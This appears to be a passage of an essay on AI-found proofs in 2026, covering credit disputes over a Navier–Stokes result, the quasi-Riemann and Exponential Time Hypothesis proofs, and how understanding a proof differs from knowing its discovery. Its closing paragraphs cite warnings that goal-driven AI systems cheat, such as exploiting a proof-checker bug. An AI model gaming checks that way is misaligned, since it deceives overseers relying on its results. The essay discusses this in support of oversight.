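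OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI started on 1 September after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and assigned versions A and B and versions C and D to separate groups of agents. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 of them first found a breakdown for the Euler equations without any force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier-Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

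This account weakens one part of Buckmaster's inference, because the official statement includes the forced versions and a company that tried every version would reach them without a leak. But the account doesn't explain where the agents got their construction. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, calling them the heroes of the story. OpenAI's announcement recognises Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler problem but doesn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The agents' logs could show whether any agent opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers and when the method first appeared in the 2.7 million messages. Even if no agent opened the papers, the agents may have recalled the method from training.

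The two sides also disagree about human help. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's reply that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Both descriptions could be fair. By OpenAI's account, staff decided what the agents worked on and which results the agents saw, and this can matter a great deal even if no person contributed a mathematical idea. The rumour also helped, since it suggested that the problems were within reach. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. Publishing them with timestamps would let other people judge how much humans helped.

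OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a stronger denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Both statements can be true, because the project had lasted about a year and the stronger denial covers only the last two months.

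OpenAI also notes that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result has no external force. These differences are good evidence against copying, but they don't rule out a subtler influence through training. TNW says it would help to know which products and plans the pair used and whether that data was eligible for training, and to see the agents' logs. A dated inventory of the training data would be even more direct, because if it contained nothing from the pair's sessions, their drafts could not have reached the model through training.

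Buckmaster and Bubeck also give conflicting accounts of their private calls. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from his own work. Messages or recordings might settle that dispute, but they wouldn't show where the proof came from. There are similar questions about Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result, for which Bubeck says they used internal Anthropic models. Working out what Claude, Codex and the two mathematicians each contributed would require the pair's chats and dated drafts.

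## Understanding a proof without knowing how it was found

People can learn why the flow in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes construction breaks down without settling the dispute over the construction's source. Any argument that makes the fluid's behavior clear will do, but explaining how the agents came to the construction means establishing what happened in September 2026. People often confuse the two questions, perhaps because they can usually ask the same human author both.

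Understanding why a theorem is true is different from knowing how its proof was found. For example, consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 always add up to a square. An *n* × *n* square of pebbles becomes the next square when you add an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 pebbles, which is the next odd number. This explains the theorem just as well if the person who proved it never thought of pebbles.

### How number theorists unpacked the quasi-Riemann proof

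The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that the zeros of the zeta function have real part ½. A quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the much weaker claim that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Until October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. That month, OpenAI released a model's proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker one.

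The main paper is 199 pages long. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release, OpenAI also published a human-edited companion paper that reaches the weaker bound of 11/12. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) complains that most of the 722 manuscripts are unreadable and that a journal would reject them without review, so the edited version helped. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the number theorist Alexander Dunn believes the 11/12 manuscript is correct and is reviewing it and its sources with other mathematicians. Dunn and Radziwiłł were well placed to read it because the proof uses techniques they had developed for a different problem, which Dunn had not expected.

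In outline, the argument concerns the Möbius function μ(*n*), which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides *n*, and otherwise 1 or −1, depending on whether *n* has an even or odd number of prime factors. A zero with a large real part would make the running total of μ(*n*) large, so it is enough to show that the total up to *D* stays below roughly *D* to the power 7/8.

The proof places this sum in a family of similar sums, one for each number *u*, by multiplying every term by a factor called a sextic symbol. When *u* is the sixth power of a prime, the factor is nearly always 1, so that member of the family is almost a copy of the original sum. A limit on the total of all the squared sums then limits the original. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the squares add up to at most 1,000,000 and that the family contains 100 copies. Each copy can be at most 100, since 100 × 100² = 1,000,000.

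Limiting the squares is the hard part. A classical technique, Poisson summation, turns the sum over *u* into one involving sextic Gauss sums, which are sums of certain complex numbers of length 1. A known identity then absorbs the irregular signs of μ(*n*) and leaves cubic Gauss sums. These are the coefficients of a highly symmetric function that mathematicians already had tools to work with.

Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It connected old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. The survey's initial search found no earlier use of this kind of symmetry to bound Möbius sums, so the combination seems to be new.

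One way to test whether people understand a proof is to see if they can change it. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original's exact formulas but varies the lengths of the sums to get better bounds. In one part, it uses each new bound to prove the next. Cureton and Thorner extended the result to Dedekind zeta functions, which play the same role for number fields as the zeta function for whole numbers. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) describes this extension and uses it to sharpen its own theorems. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) works with Gaussian integers instead and reaches only 599/600.

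This test is less decisive than it used to be, because AI systems helped with the changes. Codex helped search for better bounds, and AxiomProver generated the proof for Dedekind zeta functions. For the version with Gaussian integers, the author had the idea, a GPT model wrote the first proof, and the author improved it. Dunn and Radziwiłł's reading is better evidence that people understand the argument, but reading it taught them little about how the model found it. They can trace the Gauss sums to their own papers, but they can't tell from the proof whether the model started with those papers and looked for a use for them, or started with the Möbius function and tried one family after another.

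In November, the 17-million-line proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded the October bound for the zeta function, but mathematicians can still explain the October proof better.

### Simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

Researchers moved even faster with a result in computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. A typical condition is "*x* is true or *y* is false or *z* is true". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above 0. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm for which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*.

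Anthropic then posted its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The preprint site Hexagon labels the paper's text as mainly AI-generated and lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended starting with O'Donnell's and praised both for aiming at simplicity rather than the best bound. O'Donnell and Kintali could give up speed because the hypothesis rules out every exponent that grows more slowly than *cn*. An algorithm that divides the exponent by log log *n* is slower than one that divides it by √log *n*, but both refute the hypothesis.

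A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement on AI. They used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions, but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. This brief account covers only how Mazor and Pass found their proof, not how OpenAI's model or Claude found theirs.

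Readers can also learn things about an algorithm that its authors didn't mention. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in the algorithm's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops trying every possibility. The version with the best bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the clever part of the algorithm will never run in practice. Szeider needed the paper for this calculation, but a transcript of the model's reasoning would not have helped.

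A theorem can also have more than one proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions an independent proof that uses a different method to recover the bounds in Claude's August result on zeta zeros. Someone who studies only that proof can understand why the bounds hold without knowing how Claude reached them.

### Likely stories

Teachers of mathematics have long had to explain discoveries without a record of them. In the preface to *How to Solve It* (1945), George Pólya recalls a student, plainly himself, who could follow each solution in a lecture but wondered how anyone could have invented it. Pólya responded by teaching questions that might lead a person to the solution, such as whether they know a related problem or can solve a simpler one. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), he wrote that he could not tell the true story of a discovery, because nobody really knows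 it, and that he would make up a likely one.

In an appendix to *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos complained that the mathematical style of beginning with finished definitions "hides the struggle, hides the adventure". One of his examples is uniform convergence, a strict condition on infinite sums of functions that textbooks often introduce without explaining why it is useful. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had claimed in 1821 that a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous, but counterexamples with jumps were already known. In 1847, Philipp Ludwig von Seidel arrived at the new condition by searching Cauchy's proof for an unstated assumption. Lakatos's own classroom dialogue also departs from the actual history. He called it a distilled, rationally reconstructed history and left the real one to the footnotes.

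Timothy Gowers has tried to make the standard precise enough for a computer. In 2022, he announced a project to write a program that finds proofs as people do. Part of the plan was to collect "motivated proofs", in which the state of the problem could have led a solver to each step. The software would offer only a limited set of moves, so that nobody could introduce an unmotivated formula and check it afterwards.

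A small theorem shows the difference between understanding a proof and knowing how it was found. For every whole number *n* above 1, *n*⁴ + 4 is not prime. An unmotivated proof begins, "Observe that *n*⁴ + 4 = (*n*² + 2*n* + 2)(*n*² − 2*n* + 2)." Multiplying out the brackets confirms this, and both factors are larger than 1, so the proof is complete. But a student may well ask how anyone found the factors.

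A motivated version starts from the goal of writing the number as a product. The student knows that a difference of two squares always factorises, as *a*² − *b*² = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). The number *n*⁴ + 4 is a sum of two squares, (*n*²)² + 2². Squaring *n*² + 2 gives *n*⁴ + 4*n*² + 4, which is too big by 4*n*². That excess is a square, (2*n*)², so *n*⁴ + 4 = (*n*² + 2)² − (2*n*)², and the two factors follow.

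This is a good explanation, but there are other ways to find the factors. Another solver could list 5 = 1 × 5, 20 = 2 × 10, 85 = 5 × 17 and 260 = 10 × 26, and notice that every factor is one more than a square. That suggests (*n* − 1)² + 1 and (*n* + 1)² + 1, which are the same two factors. A third could solve *x*⁴ = −4 in complex numbers and pair up the solutions. A program could find the factors without any insight by multiplying *n*² + *an* + *b* by *n*² + *cn* + *d* for all whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from −5 to 5, which would take at most 14,641 attempts.

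Whoever wrote the motivated version had the proof and a sense of what people find natural, but no record of the search. Their version therefore can't contain any evidence about the search that wasn't already in the proof, though it can suggest something to look for in a log. It may be a decent guess at how a student found the proof, because many students would try a difference of squares. It's a poorer guess for a model that may have made thousands of attempts and whose habits may differ from a student's.

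Teaching a proof well also means leaving out details that a historian would want. A clear explanation of sub-agent E2's proof about zeta zeros would go straight to the positive eigenvalues and omit the failed first attempt with negative ones that appears in Anthropic's transcript.

Measuring how hard a step is to find doesn't solve this problem. *Proof Perplexity* (2026) tests whether each step of a proof can be recovered from a library and the earlier steps within a fixed search budget. When it applies this test to Claude's two-thirds theorem, it uses data from the Lean version of the proof because there is no live prover log. The result can show that some search could have found a step easily, but not that Claude's did. A step that is easy to find can also be unmotivated, since blind multiplication quickly finds the factors of *n*⁴ + 4.

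### What people want from a proof

De Toffoli and Duede want proofs that people can share and learn from, partly because a reader can, in principle, check such a proof alone and believe it without relying on anyone's word. With a Lean proof that nobody can follow, the reader has to trust the software and the people who ran it. Poor writing can also make a proof slower to check. In August, Alpöge used Claude to write a nearly 100-page paper on a question about the six-dimensional sphere. Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check."

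The best objection to De Toffoli and Duede is that if an argument counts as a proof only once people can understand it, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis may have become a proof two days after its release, when O'Donnell explained it, without any change to its text. It seems simpler to say that OpenAI had a proof on the first day and people understood it on the third. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that O'Donnell's text is the proof and OpenAI's was raw material for it. Either way, their standard applies to the argument, so a clear proof would meet it even if nobody ever learned how the model found that proof.

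Other people think a checked proof settles the matter. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* quotes Kevin Buzzard on the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 by having a computer check thousands of cases. Many were upset at the time, but the theorem is now in textbooks. Buzzard also points out that a paper can have twenty authors who each understand only their own part. Marc Lackenby of Oxford says that if an AI system could propose, test and verify a proof by itself, "then you've won."

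This view is hard to fault if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually want more than that. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a coffee break at a 2024 workshop at Harvard, where a group agreed that it made no difference whether a human or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. The four-colour theorem is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because people devised the strategy and used the computer only to check the cases. With some AI proofs, people don't yet know the strategy.

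Some mathematicians care about the search because they hope to reuse its methods, but finished proofs already give them much of what they want. *What the Machine Invented* lists the reusable techniques in each of OpenAI's manuscripts. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) derives a general result about computation from the existence of a fast 3-SAT algorithm alone, and a stronger one from the details of the proof.

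Within 24 hours of the refutations, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, used their central counting method to factor whole numbers. The number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number being factored. The best earlier guarantee for a method without randomness was about the fifth root of that number. Rousseau's method finds a divisor by counting divisors according to their first binary digits. For example, 91 has one divisor with three binary digits, and counting shows that it begins with 11 and then that it is 111, which is 7. Rousseau remarks that no human-readable explanation of the refutations existed at the time of writing, so reusing the method required neither a clear exposition nor a history of the search.

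The strongest argument for wanting the history is that a finished proof shows a method working once, but not when to try it. The 7/8 proof contains the one family of sums that succeeded, while a record of the search might include ten that failed, and knowing why they failed could save other people months. A teacher can make up a story of success, as Pólya did, and it will help students whether or not it is true. Made-up failures are much less useful, because somebody still has to find out whether those approaches fail.

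Even a helpful story about how a proof was found can do harm if it hides behaviour that overseers of AI systems need to know about. Terence Tao warned in Live Science that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. An overseer may need to know whether a model tried to exploit a bug in the proof checker before it found a valid argument. The valid argument and any explanation of it would look the same whether or not the model had tried this.

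A correct proof is safe to use whatever the model tried first, so one could argue that this kind of oversight matters least in mathematics. But the same models also write software and give advice, and a proof checker cannot certify most of that work. People may have to judge those answers partly by the reasoning the model gives for them. Mathematics is a good place to find out how far they can trust such reasoning, because researchers can establish that an answer is right and then study the reasoning separately.
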